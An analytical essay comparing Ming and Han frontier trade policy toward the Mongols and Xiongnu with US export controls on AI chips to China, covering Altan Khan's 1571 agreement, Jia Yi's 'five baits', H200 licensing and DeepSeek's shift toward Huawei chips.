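Altan led the Tümed Mongols, who lived just beyond the garrison city of Datong in northern Shanxi. In 1541 he sent two envoys there: a Mongol named Kenqie, and Shi Tianjue, a Ming soldier's son whom Mongols had kidnapped as a child. Cui's *The Ming-Mongol Wars and Borderland Society in the Mid-Sixteenth Century* reports that they asked for permission to bring tribute, because the court accepted trade only under the name of tribute. They warned that Altan would attack the border towns if the emperor did not agree. The Jiajing emperor resented the threat, suspected a plot and refused. When Shi Tianjue returned with the same request in 1542, a newly appointed official executed both envoys, and the court praised him for it.

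The raids resumed, in what the historian Peter Perdue calls a cycle of "request, refusal, raid". Officials on the border, who had to deal with the raids, were often more willing to trade than those in Beijing. In 1546 Ming soldiers killed another group of Altan's envoys, and Weng Wanda, the governor of the region, urged the emperor to accept the Mongols' request. The Ministry of War answered that Mongols could not be trusted and pardoned the soldiers.

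Even the hope of trade may have restrained Altan. While he waited for an answer to his first request, some Mongols robbed some Chinese soldiers and carried them off. An official at Datong reported that Altan punished the robbers and sent the soldiers home with their belongings. The court refused his request anyway. In the inequality (p − q) × D > C, a court that refuses to trade however the buyer behaves sets both p and q at 1, so the left side is zero. The Mongols' desire for silk and grain gave the Ming no leverage as long as good conduct could not win them trade.

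In 1550 Altan's army crossed the Great Wall and surrounded Beijing. The attack led the court to open a horse market near Datong the following year, after a decade of requests had failed. The market was too small to satisfy the Mongols, and the court would not let poor Mongols exchange horses for grain. Raiding continued, and when the Ming complained, Altan replied that he could not stop people who had no food, and that China had thieves too despite its strict laws. The emperor closed the market in 1552. That year a Ming interpreter lured Altan's next envoy across the border, and the Ming executed him as well.

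The raids of 1551 and 1552 are evidence against Fang's rule, since a market was open at the time. But the market lasted little more than a year and offered nothing to the herders most likely to raid for food. Altan sent no more envoys to the Ming until 1570. From 1557 he took more than 10,000 horsemen into each battle, often with the help of Chinese who had settled in his territory, and after 1562 he raided the counties around Beijing.

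### The agreement of 1571

The war ended after a family quarrel. As Temur Temule recounts in *16세기 몽골의 위태로운 경계로서의 만리장성*, Altan offended a chief of the Ordos Mongols by taking a girl promised to him, then gave the chief the fiancée of Altan's grandson, Daičing Ejei. On 16 October 1570 Daičing Ejei fled to a Ming fort near Datong and surrendered. Governor-general Wang Chonggu and Fang Fengshi decided to hold him hostage. Altan broke off a campaign in the west and sent cavalry to patrol around the fort.

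Wang offered to return the grandson in exchange for Zhao Quan, a leader of the Chinese settlers who had been helping Altan to plan his raids. Altan delivered Zhao in December, and Ming troops escorted Daičing Ejei to the border the next morning. During the talks Altan again proposed tribute and trade. This time he had the support of Wang and Fang, who had powerful allies at court, and the two sides reached an agreement in April 1571. These were the main terms and the orders that went with them:

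- Altan accepted a Ming title, promised to send tribute and swore not to raid the border.
- The Ming opened border markets, but chose the places, the dates and the merchants.
- The Ming forbade its own commanders to raid the Mongols, on pain of death.
- Each side stopped taking in people who fled from the other. If the Ming accepted Chinese who left Altan's territory, it had to compensate the Mongols.

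The Ordos and Qarachin Mongols joined the agreement. The Chahar Mongols, who lived further east, near Liaodong, did not.

The clause on fugitives reduced the number of people returning from Mongol territory. Tseng (2024), in *The Cross-border Perception of Bayising (Pansheng 板升) among Government Officials*, cites Ming records of 4,787 people returning in 1571, but only 15 in 1574 and 12 in 1575. Some officials feared that calling more people home would endanger the peace, and the Mongols' demands for compensation gave others a reason to turn them away. The Ming had therefore given up some control over its subjects in return for peace.

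### How well the peace held

Fighting declined on the border west of Beijing. Qiu Zhonglin (邱仲麟, 2012), in *採集、捕獵與墾種* (roughly, "Gathering, hunting and farming"), writes that this made it safer for Chinese farmers to work land beyond the frontier, though he found few records of anyone doing so. The historian Cao Yongnian, whom Temule quotes, says the peace lasted without major change until the end of the dynasty in 1644.

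The area around Qinghai Lake, far to the south-west, was less peaceful. Hu's *Competing Visions for the Turquoise Sea* describes how Altan's son Bingtu moved close to a weakly defended part of Sichuan in the 1570s. Altan said his son was there because the nearest market was too far away. Fang Fengshi advised the court that a closer market would quiet Bingtu, and the court opened one at Biandu Kou in 1575. It ran for a month every year from 1576 to 1580, so when Fang made his remark in 1577, his advice seemed to be working.

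In 1581, however, followers of Altan's son Bingtu crossed the border near Xining, killed civilians and seized livestock. The Ming did not retaliate but told Altan to enforce the treaty, and he made Bingtu apologise and pay restitution. Market access had not been enough to restrain Bingtu's men, but Altan had a title and a treaty to protect and could still hold his son responsible for the raid.

Altan died in 1582, and his successors had less control. In 1583 Mongols raided the Fan, herding peoples who lived around the lake, killing or injuring more than 1,000 people and taking more than 4,000 animals. The treaty protected Han Chinese, and a senior minister told frontier commanders not to intervene when the victims were Fan. The Chinese side was therefore peaceful partly because raiders had turned to other victims.

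War broke out in 1590, when a chief named Qolachi joined forces with Cherik, Altan's grandson and heir, and they defeated a Ming army. Hu stresses Qolachi's ambition, but a leading Ming minister of the time blamed reckless Ming soldiers. The commander Zheng Luo tried to make Cherik leave the region by threatening to end his tribute privileges and close his markets. Cherik stayed until the winter of 1592, withdrawing after Zheng had hinted that the emperor might raise other Mongol nobles to Cherik's own rank. Zheng had also restricted the Mongols' routes and won over many of the Fan, so we can't be sure the hint decided the matter. But the threat to stop trade had not made Cherik leave by itself.

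### What the peace did for defence spending

If the agreement worked, we might expect the Ming to have spent less on its northern garrisons. Lai Jiancheng's (賴建誠, 2007) *邊鎮糧餉* (roughly, "Provisions for the frontier garrisons") collects their budgets. The totals for the whole frontier cover nine garrisons in 1549 but thirteen in 1582, so the table follows the same garrisons over time. It adds together the budgets of the three that mainly faced Altan (Xuanfu, Datong and Shanxi) and compares them with Liaodong's, where fighting with the Chahar continued.

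| Garrisons | Year | Soldiers | Silver (million taels) | Grain listed separately (shi, about 100 litres each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing Altan | 1549 | 202,321 | 3.02 | none |
| Facing Altan | 1582 | 219,864 | 3.35 | 182,000 |
| Facing Altan | 1593 | 215,981 | 2.50 | 316,000 |
| Liaodong | 1549 | 81,443 | 0.50 | none |
| Liaodong | 1582 | 83,324 | 0.71 | 279,000 |
| Liaodong | 1593 | 83,324 | 0.94 | 379,000 |

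In 1582, eleven years after the agreement, the garrisons facing Altan had more soldiers than in 1549 and 11% more silver, while Liaodong's silver had risen by 43%. By 1593 the garrisons facing Altan's successors received a quarter less silver than in 1582, though more grain, while Liaodong's silver had risen by another third. This is roughly what we would expect if peace saved money. But Japan invaded Korea in 1592, and Ming armies passed through Liaodong to fight there, which must have raised its costs. The figures also leave out the 1560s, when the war with Altan was at its worst, so the saving may have been greater than it appears from the table.

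The national treasury paid only part of these budgets. According to Lai, its payments to the frontier fell from 2.8 million taels in 1570 to 2.6 million in 1577, then rose to 3.4 million in 1590, although the categories vary from year to year. The Ming kept its army and used the quiet years to build continuous walls on the edge of the Qinghai Lake region, so it was not relying on trade alone to keep the Mongols away.

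### Why the two sides settled in 1571

Cao Yongnian argues that the decisive changes were on the Mongol side. A series of natural disasters had weakened Altan's people, and Mongol nobles had fallen out with the Chinese settlers who encouraged the raids. These pressures made Altan ready to negotiate, so Cao concludes that "the real initiative was with Altan Khan". If Cao is right, the offer of trade worked partly because it came when Altan was already weak.

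Another historian, Dalizhabu, replies that Altan had wanted trade all along, and that it was the Ming that changed its policy, because it could no longer pay for the war its isolation had caused. He also doubts that Altan had quarrelled with the settlers. Mongol nobles had complete power over them, so Altan could trade away their leaders even if he was on good terms with them.

Ming budget figures support Dalizhabu's argument. In 1568 Zhang Juzheng, a minister who later backed the agreement, warned the emperor that the treasury took in about 2.5 million taels a year and paid out more than 4 million. In 1577 it took in 4.36 million and paid out 3.49 million. Most of that improvement came from higher revenue, so peace alone did not repair the Ming's finances. But Zhang's warning shows that the cost of the frontier seriously worried the court before Daičing Ejei's defection.

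Dalizhabu's strongest point is that Altan first asked for trade in 1541, so his wish for it cannot by itself explain why peace came thirty years later. Cao's account better explains why Altan accepted these particular terms, including the surrender of Zhao Quan and a rank below the emperor's. Chance plays little part in either account, but without the defection, which gave the Ming a hostage and Altan an urgent reason to talk, the war might have gone on for years.

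The Jiajing emperor's death also mattered. He had personally opposed trade with the Mongols, and his successor, who took the throne in 1567, relied more on his ministers. The change of emperor was not enough on its own, since the agreement took another four years. It had a quicker effect on the coast, where the new emperor began to license private overseas trade in 1567.

The coast provides a better statistical test of whether trade brought peace than anything available for the steppe. In *Autarky and the Rise and Fall of Piracy in Ming China*, Kung and Ma (2014) counted pirate attacks on all 33 coastal prefectures from 1371 to 1640. Attacks averaged about one a year for nearly two centuries, then rose to more than thirty a year between 1550 and 1567, when the court strictly enforced its ban on overseas trade. If the ban caused the rise, attacks should have increased most in the places with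 the most to sell abroad, so Kung and Ma compared 11 silk-producing prefectures with the rest before, during and after the crackdown. The increase in attacks was 1.3 times greater in the silk-producing prefectures, and the difference disappeared after 1567.

This is good evidence that the Ming caused violence by suppressing trade. But most of the pirates were Chinese, and many were merchants who had lost their living and could return to it when trade became legal. Altan had an army, rival chiefs to manage and many grievances against Ming troops, so legal trade would not necessarily have satisfied him.

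### The generals who profited from raiding

Ming commanders had their own reasons to keep the war going. Their troops regularly crossed the border to attack Mongol camps (*daochao*, "destroying the dens") and steal horses (*ganma*, "driving horses"). On one expedition in 1544 they killed 52 Mongols and took more than 1,000 horses. The raiders were often retainers, private soldiers who served a particular general. Before 1571 the government paid them no salary, so they lived off what they took. The generals also earned promotion for enemies killed.

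Two of the leading generals, Ma Fang and Zhao Ke, opposed the peace. Ma had 696 retainers and Zhao had 1,241, according to a 1571 report by the minister of war. Early that year, Ming envoys told the Qarachin Mongols that the generals were resisting the talks because they feared losing this income. Wang Chonggu punished some of the generals and banned the raids. After the agreement, the government won over Ma and Zhao by promoting them and beginning to pay their retainers.

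The best evidence for Temule's view that Mongol attacks were often revenge comes from early 1571, when Ordos Mongols attacked a Ming fort after retainers had stolen their horses. Wang's ban had not yet reached that part of the border, and Temule writes that the fighting there stopped once it did. Altan's letter of thanks to the emperor also included a complaint that Ming troops had killed his people, taken their horses and burned their pasture. Ming officials polished the letter in translation, and Wang had a reason to leave the complaint in because he was trying to stop the raids. But the letter also mentioned that the Mongols were short of clothes without a market, so it contains evidence for both revenge and lack of trade as explanations.

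The Ming raids may also have helped persuade some Mongols to negotiate. The Ordos chief's envoy said his people had suffered so much from the raids that they could not live in peace. Wang, who had organised many raids in an earlier post, claimed that Ming troops in four western districts had killed more than 3,000 Mongols in five years. He wanted credit for the campaign, so the number may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, the Ordos had military as well as commercial reasons to accept the agreement.

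For most of the border, the markets opened and the Ming raids stopped at the same time, so we cannot separate their effects by looking there. Other places and years provide some of the missing combinations:

| | Ming troops raided the Mongols | Ming troops did not raid |
|---|---|---|
| **No agreed trade** | Most of the border before 1571, and the Chahar front in Liaodong afterwards: fighting continued | Jizhou, near Beijing, in the 1550s and 1560s: Mongols still attacked the area |
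| **Trade open** | The Datong market of 1551–52, with no ban on Ming raids: fighting continued | The western border after 1571: fighting declined |

This suggests that peace needed both open markets and restraint by Ming troops, but the two cases with only one of these are poor tests. The Datong market was small and brief. Troops at Jizhou stayed behind their walls, but the Mongols who attacked the area around Beijing could have been retaliating for raids elsewhere. Liaodong is more informative. Its governor complained in 1571 that the ban prevented his men from striking back, the court let them resume their raids, and a cycle of attacks and reprisals with the Chahar followed. But the Chahar had also stayed out of the trade agreement, so this case does not show whether trade or restraint mattered more.

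### Drought and cold on the steppe

Weather also affected how often nomads attacked. Bai and Kung (2011), in *Climate Shocks and Sino-nomadic Conflict*, compared decades over more than two thousand years, using droughts and floods as a substitute for rainfall measurements. They found that nomads invaded Chinese territory more often in decades with less rain. Raids cannot cause a drought, so the link is unlikely to run the other way. Qiang Chen (2015), in *Climate shocks, dynastic cycles and nomadic conquests*, found that drought also made nomads more likely to conquer China, as did the age of the ruling dynasty, which he treats as a sign of weakness.

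These results fit the view that hardship drove nomads to attack. They also make it more plausible that the natural disasters Cao cites influenced Altan. But over the two thousand years, shortages usually went with more fighting, while in 1570 they may have encouraged him to make peace, perhaps because the Ming was now willing to trade. To test this, we would need to know whether drought led to fewer raids when markets were open than when they were closed. We can't learn this from a two-thousand-year average because the markets opened and closed many times over that period.

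Drought may also have made the border easier to attack, since a dry decade could ruin Chinese harvests and leave garrisons hungry. The correlation with rainfall would look much the same whether drought led to attacks by reducing the herders' food supply or by weakening the garrisons.

Yin (2020), in *Climate Shocks, Political Institutions, and Nomadic Invasions in Early Modern East Asia*, found that between 1368 and 1840, under the Ming and Qing, Mongol invasions were more likely when temperatures were higher. Yin argues that the Mongols were a loose union of tribes and could not gather enough men and supplies for a war in cold years. The more centralised Manchus could, and they were more likely to invade when it was cold. This does not contradict Bai and Kung, whose finding concerns rainfall, but it means that need alone cannot predict a Mongol attack, because a people in trouble may be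 too weak to fight.

### A bargain that bound both sides

Refusing all trade badly harmed the Ming and gave Altan no reason to restrain his followers. His envoys brought a request to Datong in 1541, and thirty years later the Ming accepted much the same one. The later results were more mixed than Fang Fengshi's rule implies, but the western border was safer after 1571 than in the decades before.

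The Ming got this peace by trading concessions with Altan, not by setting conditions and waiting for him to meet them. They held his grandson while his cavalry waited outside the fort. Altan surrendered Zhao Quan and accepted a lower rank. The Ming opened markets, stopped their generals from raiding, found money for the generals' retainers and agreed to compensate the Mongols for any Chinese settlers the Ming took back. When Zheng Luo later tried to use market access purely as a threat, Cherik ignored him. For chip policy, 1571 is therefore a better precedent for a negotiated agreement that limits both supplier and buyer than for licences whose terms Washington sets and changes alone.

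## Creating dependence on purpose, and how buyers respond

The Ming court took the Mongols' desire for Chinese goods as given. Some Han advisers had earlier proposed creating such a desire by giving the Xiongnu goods so attractive that they would become unable to do without them. American officials have defended chip sales to China in similar terms. But a buyer who understands the plan can refuse the goods, ration them or learn to make them at home.

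### Lou Jing's marriage plan and Jia Yi's five baits

Lou Jing had won the trust of Liu Bang, the first Han emperor, by being right about Pingcheng. According to the *Shiji*, he visited the Xiongnu as an envoy before the battle, saw only thin animals and weak men, and warned that they must be hiding their best troops. Liu Bang imprisoned him and marched north into the trap. Afterwards he released Lou Jing and asked him what to do next.

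Lou Jing advised the Han emperor to marry his eldest daughter by the empress to Maodun, the chanyu, and to send gifts several times a year, chosen from what the Han had in surplus and the Xiongnu lacked. He expected that Maodun would want the gifts to continue, and so would make her his chief wife and her son his heir. Han envoys would teach the Xiongnu etiquette. The next chanyu would be the emperor's grandson, and no grandson would dare to treat his grandfather as an equal. In the translation that The Scholar's Stage quotes, Lou Jing promised that "the Xiongnu will gradually become your subjects" without a battle.

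The plan used goods only to make the marriage attractive and relied on family duty after that. Lou Jing also warned that sending a false princess would be useless, because the Xiongnu would find out and not honour her. The empress refused to give up her daughter, and the court sent another girl anyway.

Jia Yi, who advised Emperor Wen about twenty-five years later, relied much more on the goods themselves. The *Xin shu* ("New Writings"), a collection of his essays that later editors may have altered, describes five baits for Xiongnu envoys and nobles who came over to the Han:

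- fine clothes and carriages, to corrupt their eyes
- rich food, to corrupt their mouths
- music and women, to corrupt their ears
- tall houses, full granaries and slaves, to corrupt their stomachs
- banquets at which the emperor himself paid them attention, to corrupt their minds

Jia Yi expected other Xiongnu to hear of this treatment and want it too. He proposed large border markets for ordinary herders, with one or two hundred people selling each kind of food and drink at every gate. He wrote that the Xiongnu would then settle under the Great Wall and attack any of their rulers who tried to move them back north.

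Lou Jing had hoped to control the Xiongnu through the chanyu, whereas Jia Yi hoped to take the chanyu's followers away from him. Jia Yi's plan would have weakened the one man who could order the raids to stop. Emperor Wen did not adopt it, and Ban Gu, who wrote most of the *Hanshu*, later judged it impractical.

### Luttwak's reading and Greer's reply

In *The Rise of China vs. the Logic of Strategy* (2012) and a later essay, Edward Luttwak presents these ideas as a lasting part of Chinese statecraft. Translators usually call the method "corruption", but Luttwak prefers "addiction" or "induced economic dependence". In his account, the Han first gave the Xiongnu free silk and woollen cloth so they would stop relying on their own furs and felt. Later, when the Han were stronger, they supplied the same goods only in exchange for services.

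Tanner Greer, who writes The Scholar's Stage, agrees that the early treaties had roughly this aim, but calls the policy "a complete and utter failure". His main evidence is the repeated invasions and costlier treaties before 133 BCE. He also doubts that Chinese ideas of family duty could have restrained a people whose ruler, Maodun, had murdered his own father to take power. The Xiongnu were eager to seize Chinese goods, he writes, but never depended on them economically.

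That last claim is hard to reconcile with his point that a chanyu needed luxuries to keep his followers, unless it applies only to ordinary herders. If the ruler did depend on the goods, the Han still could not exploit that dependence for decades, because they could not yet defend the border if they stopped paying, and by the time they could, they had chosen war.

Greer has the better case on whether goods subdued the Xiongnu. Huhanye's submission in 51 BCE resembles Luttwak's later stage, but it followed a long war and a Xiongnu civil war. Luttwak is right that some Han advisers hoped goods would subdue the Xiongnu, although "induced economic dependence" describes Jia Yi's plan better than Lou Jing's. The court followed neither plan as proposed. It sent a different bride from the one Lou Jing wanted and never built Jia Yi's markets on the scale he wanted, so the invasions are evidence against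 the treaties as the court carried them out, and weaker evidence against the theory.

### Zhonghang Yue's warning

Around 174 BCE Emperor Wen ordered a eunuch named Zhonghang Yue to accompany a new bride to the Xiongnu. Zhonghang Yue did not want to go and warned that he would make trouble for the Han if forced. He defected to the chanyu as soon as he arrived.

Chapter 110 of the *Shiji*, which Burton Watson translated in *Records of the Grand Historian*, reports the advice Zhonghang Yue gave the Xiongnu. He said that all the Xiongnu together were fewer than the people of one Han province, but they were strong because they ate and dressed differently from the Chinese and so needed nothing from them. If the chanyu changed his people's customs because he liked Chinese things, the Han could win over the whole nation with no more than a fifth of its goods. He suggested that the Xiongnu ride through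 thorn bushes in Han silk, so that everyone could see it tear and would value felt and leather. He also suggested that they throw away Han food to show that milk and kumiss (fermented mare's milk) were better.

He had no objection to useful Chinese methods, and taught the chanyu's staff to keep written counts of people and animals. He did not want the Han to stop their deliveries either, since he insisted on goods of high quality. These positions are compatible if he wanted the chanyu to have goods to give away but did not want ordinary Xiongnu to need them. The Xiongnu took only some of this advice, and were still burying their leaders with Chinese silk and lacquer two centuries later.

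Jia Yi and Zhonghang Yue were therefore on opposite sides but held much the same theory of how goods could weaken the Xiongnu. Jia Yi knew of Zhonghang Yue and promised the emperor that his plan would let the Han tie a rope round the chanyu's neck and flog Zhonghang Yue's back. Sima Qian wrote the surviving version of Zhonghang Yue's speech decades later and may have used it to criticise Han policy, so it is not firm evidence of what the Xiongnu court believed.

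### The farms of Bayising

Altan Khan's people still had grain when the Ming refused to trade, because Chinese farmers were growing it for them on Mongol land. The farmers lived in settlements called Bayising, on the plain around present-day Hohhot. The settlers included mutineers from the Datong garrison, members of the banned White Lotus sect, people who had fled poverty or corrupt officials, and captives from Mongol raids. A Ming chronicle that Tseng cites records that Altan was ploughing with cattle by April 1546, five years after the court first refused him.

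The same chronicle puts the Chinese population at about 50,000 around 1570, while another Ming writer gives 100,000. Both are round numbers from outsiders who rarely visited. A more useful report describes 10,000 captives farming more than 6,000 hectares. If each hectare yielded 700 kilograms of grain, the harvest would have been about 4,200 tonnes, enough to feed about 19,000 people at 600 grams a day. That would have fed the farmers and about 9,000 others, or 37,000 others if grain made up a quarter of their food. This estimate makes it easier to believe the governor-general Wang Chonggu, who said that more than 10,000 Mongols relied on the harvest.

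The Ming tried to remove this source of supply. In 1560 the commander at Datong sent 3,000 soldiers, who burned buildings, killed 83 people and captured 67. Officials also offered to take settlers back, and more than 6,000 returned in 1558 and from 1562 to 1564. More might have returned if border troops had not sometimes killed people on their way back and claimed a reward for catching spies.

Bayising only partly replaced trade with China. Drought left many of its settlers hungry and eager to go home, and growing grain there did not end the Mongols' shortage of clothes, so Altan still wanted trade.

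But the farms outlasted the trade ban that had encouraged them. The Ming called few settlers home after 1571, partly because the Mongols relied on their grain. In 1575 the emperor gave the Chinese name Guihua to a new city Altan had built in the area, and it grew into a centre of trade between the two peoples. Tseng thinks the lack of regular trade may have been a primary cause of Bayising, although no Ming official in the documents he collected gave that reason. It cannot have been the only cause, since the mutineers and sect members were fleeing the Ming state and might have crossed the border anyway.

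Jia Yi's theory also survived. One Ming official noted that the settlers were asking for Chinese books to teach the Mongols, and predicted that reading them would make the Mongols much weaker within a few years.

### "Addicted to the American technology stack"

In July 2025, as the Trump administration prepared to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, Howard Lutnick explained the decision on CNBC. He said China would not get Nvidia's best, second-best or third-best chip, but that the United States should sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

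ARPU's newsletter, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick's remark angered senior Chinese officials and that regulators then told technology companies to hold back or stop new H20 orders. The account relies on unnamed sources, and the officials had other motives. In the same month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of tracking the chip or shutting it down. Nvidia denied the claims. Beijing had also been trying to build up its own chip industry for years. Lutnick's remark probably strengthened an existing policy, but it did make that policy easier to defend, because Chinese officials could quote the American commerce secretary. Zhonghang Yue had no such statement to quote when he had to persuade the chanyu that silk was a trap.

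The argument resumed when President Trump approved the H200. *Acceleration or Autonomy*, Wang and Delach's survey of Chinese state media and commentary close to policymakers, found that both sides accepted China was short of computing power. Those who wanted to buy thought slow training and limited capacity would leave Chinese AI behind. Opponents pointed to what had happened with the H20. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued in December that a temporary loosening could not restore trust, because Chinese firms would still worry about the next interruption.

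Other objections concerned the chips' effect on Chinese suppliers. Huawei and its competitors needed customers in order to improve, and each new program written for CUDA would make it harder to leave Nvidia later. The objectors agreed with Lutnick about how dependence works, just as Zhonghang Yue had agreed with Jia Yi. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, and the White House adviser David Sacks had defended the H200 sales by arguing that they would tie Chinese companies to American software.

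### Why the approved chips did not ship

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) released licensing records for approvals from December 2025 to May 2026. The records list the more than 879,000 chips as "Approved, not shipped". EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the tables are dated 11 May, so the label gives the chips' status on that day. Some chips reached China later. ByteDance and Tencent each had approval for 150,000, half from Nvidia and half from AMD, but each received only about 10,000 H200s that summer.

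Part of the early delay came from Washington. Wang and Delach report that in February the State Department was pressing for tighter terms and a security review before customers got their licences. Shepardson and Freifeld report that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". By then about ten Chinese companies had held American approval for at least two months.

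The main obstacle was on the Chinese side. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that every purchase also needed approval from China's planning agency. Regulators wanted buyers to keep most of their chips in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 chips were stored there.

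| 2026 | What Beijing reportedly allowed | H200s reported in mainland China |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 400,000 for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | None |
| July | Possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training | "Very few" |
| August | Some deliveries, with most chips kept in Hong Kong | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| November | Still no large imports | About 10,000 each for several companies |

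On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the three months to 25 October, but was no longer shipping them. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number BIS had approved. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason. The most likely reason is Beijing's refusal to admit large shipments, but everything known about that refusal comes from unnamed sources, and the Chinese ministries did not comment.

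Chinese companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million units of a weaker Nvidia card that both governments apparently tolerated, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Chinese firms could also still rent Nvidia chips abroad. The unshipped H200s are therefore good evidence that the Chinese government was willing to give up some computing power to avoid dependence, but they don't show that Chinese companies had stopped needing American chips.

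Beijing, rather than the company that would suffer from a cut-off, decided whether to accept the chips. It was already keeping H200s out, so Washington could not gain much by threatening to withhold them. A chanyu had less power to keep Chinese goods out. He could tell his court to wear felt, but he would have found it hard to keep thousands of scattered herders away from the border markets, which is why Jia Yi wanted so many cooks and wine sellers there.

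### DeepSeek's move to Huawei

In July Chinese officials had also told companies to train models on the H200s they were allowed to buy and to prefer Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). This was a sensible way to ration imports, since Chinese chips are weakest in training.

DeepSeek has gone furthest in public. In September 2026 it released programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips, including libraries for calculation and for communication between chips, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek Partners With Huawei To Develop Chip Programming Tools* (2026). On 1 December it released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers, and said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic. In a two-hour sample, users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second, according to TechNode's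 *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The system had already processed and stored most of the input text, which made the work easier.

DeepSeek also published a comparison between Huawei's Ascend card and a competitor it did not name. According to HardverFokusz.hu's Hungarian report *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026; roughly, "DeepSeek's DeepInfer code becomes open source"), the Ascend processed a third as much input as the competing card, produced about two-fifths as much output, and earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, against 318. If the competing card cost twice as much, roughly the price gap between Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's chip, the Ascend would earn about three-quarters as much per dollar of hardware. A company could run a business on those terms, especially if it could not get the better card. DeepSeek's chief,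 Liang Wenfeng, still told investors in November that Huawei was about two years behind.

The announcement does not show that DeepSeek could train its next large model on Huawei chips. DeepSeek had tried to train R2 on them and gone back to Nvidia. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so DeepSeek has added Huawei as a supplier while keeping Nvidia.

Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. In the exchange they describe, DeepSeek gets chips, because it cannot buy all the compute it needs elsewhere, and Huawei gets demanding programs and skilled engineers to improve its system. But only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended standard, so it sells the weaker ones in lower-grade versions. Bayising involved a similar exchange, in which Altan had land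 and protection to offer and the settlers knew how to farm, build walls and besiege a town.

### Do sales delay substitution or speed it up?

Lutnick's argument implies that sales delay substitution, because a company with good American chips has little reason to struggle with Chinese ones. The opposing claim is that sales and bans both speed up substitution once a buyer expects to be cut off. A ban makes the buyer need a domestic supply immediately, while a sale gives it more reason to prepare one by making it more reliant on a source it does not trust.

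A simple model shows when each claim would hold. Let L be what the buyer would lose in a cut-off if it had no substitute, r the chance of a cut-off as the buyer sees it, and K the cost of developing a substitute in advance. Preparing is worthwhile when

r × L > K,

or, put another way, when r is greater than K/L.

Suppose L is 100 and K is 30, so the buyer prepares if it thinks a cut-off is more than 30% likely. Sales then make the buyer more reliant on the supplier, and L rises to 200. If nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 15%, and the sales have encouraged substitution. But sales also take customers away from home producers, who then learn more slowly. If this raised K to 70, the threshold would be 35%, and the sales would have delayed substitution. The outcome depends on which effect is larger and on how the sales change r.

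Evidence from the years before the American controls fits Lutnick's side. Huang says Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market. In *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chu (2026) says that developers tuned their inference software for CUDA for years, while Huawei had to do the work of adapting to that software and saw slow returns. Nvidia's sales were not the only reason companies ignored Huawei's chips, which were also worse then. But private firms had little reason to pay for a substitute while they expected Nvidia's supply to continue.

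After 2022 they had more reason. The sudden stop on H20 sales must have raised r for anyone who had built on that chip. Judging by the commentary in *Economic Daily* and the government's limits on imports, the later permission to buy did not bring r back down. This supports part of the opposing claim, because sales no longer stopped China from working on a substitute.

It is much harder to establish whether the sales sped up that work. China was subsidising its chip industry by as much as $70 billion and would have backed Huawei with or without the H200. Beijing considered making companies buy a quota of Chinese chips with every H200 order, according to Wang and Delach. Each American sale would then directly create a Chinese sale, but nobody has reported that the rule took effect.

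Huawei's shortage of chips weakens both claims in the short run. If Huawei can sell everything it makes, an extra H200 does not take a hardware sale from it, and a ban does not let it produce more. Sales and bans can still affect software, because engineers choose which system to work on. DeepSeek's work on Ascend is the best example so far. Shan and Patel say it began because DeepSeek lacked compute, which suggests that scarcity did more than the offer of American chips to move the company towards Huawei.

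Bayising also supports the view that closing trade encourages substitution, and suggests that reopening trade may not reverse it. By the time trade reopened, the fields were planted and the houses built, so Altan's people kept the farms and gained the markets too. DeepSeek's code will likewise remain available even if Nvidia's chips return in large numbers. A supplier that cuts a buyer off and later relents should therefore expect less leverage than it had before.

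For sales to delay substitution, Washington would have to convince Chinese buyers that r is low. Conditional access makes this difficult, because the threat only works if buyers believe supply could stop. A buyer might still feel safe enough not to prepare for a cutoff if it meant to keep the agreed terms and trusted the supplier to enforce only those. But the Chinese government would also have to expect that it would never want to break the terms and that Washington would not add new ones.

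## Restricted goods, and goods that make the buyer stronger

Chinese courts usually sold cloth and grain to their neighbours but tried to withhold iron and weapons, much as the United States now licenses some chips for China and withholds the most powerful. A selective ban works only if the supplier can tell which goods are dangerous. That was difficult with iron, because farmers, cooks and soldiers all used it. A supplier of compute also has to consider what the buyer can gain by using it, including better AI and the income to buy more chips.

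### The Han ban on iron

According to the Humanities Institute, the Han court opened large border markets under Emperor Wen even though it feared that the Xiongnu would get iron and weapons there. In a note, Ying Shao, a scholar of the late second century CE, quotes a Han statute that forbade officials and commoners to take weapons out through the passes when they traded with foreigners. One version of the note also lists iron.

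Ying Shao was explaining a case from 121 BCE, when the Xiongnu king Hunye surrendered to the Han and brought his followers to the capital, Chang'an. The city's merchants sold them goods, and The Historian's Hut (2020) quotes Sima Qian's report that the authorities condemned 500 or more of the sellers to death for trading in contraband. The minister Ji An protested that ordinary people could not have known that a sale in the city broke a law about the frontier. Ying Shao's note gives the official answer, that the law also applied in the capital. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 follows similar reasoning, since it depends on who the customer is, wherever the chips are.

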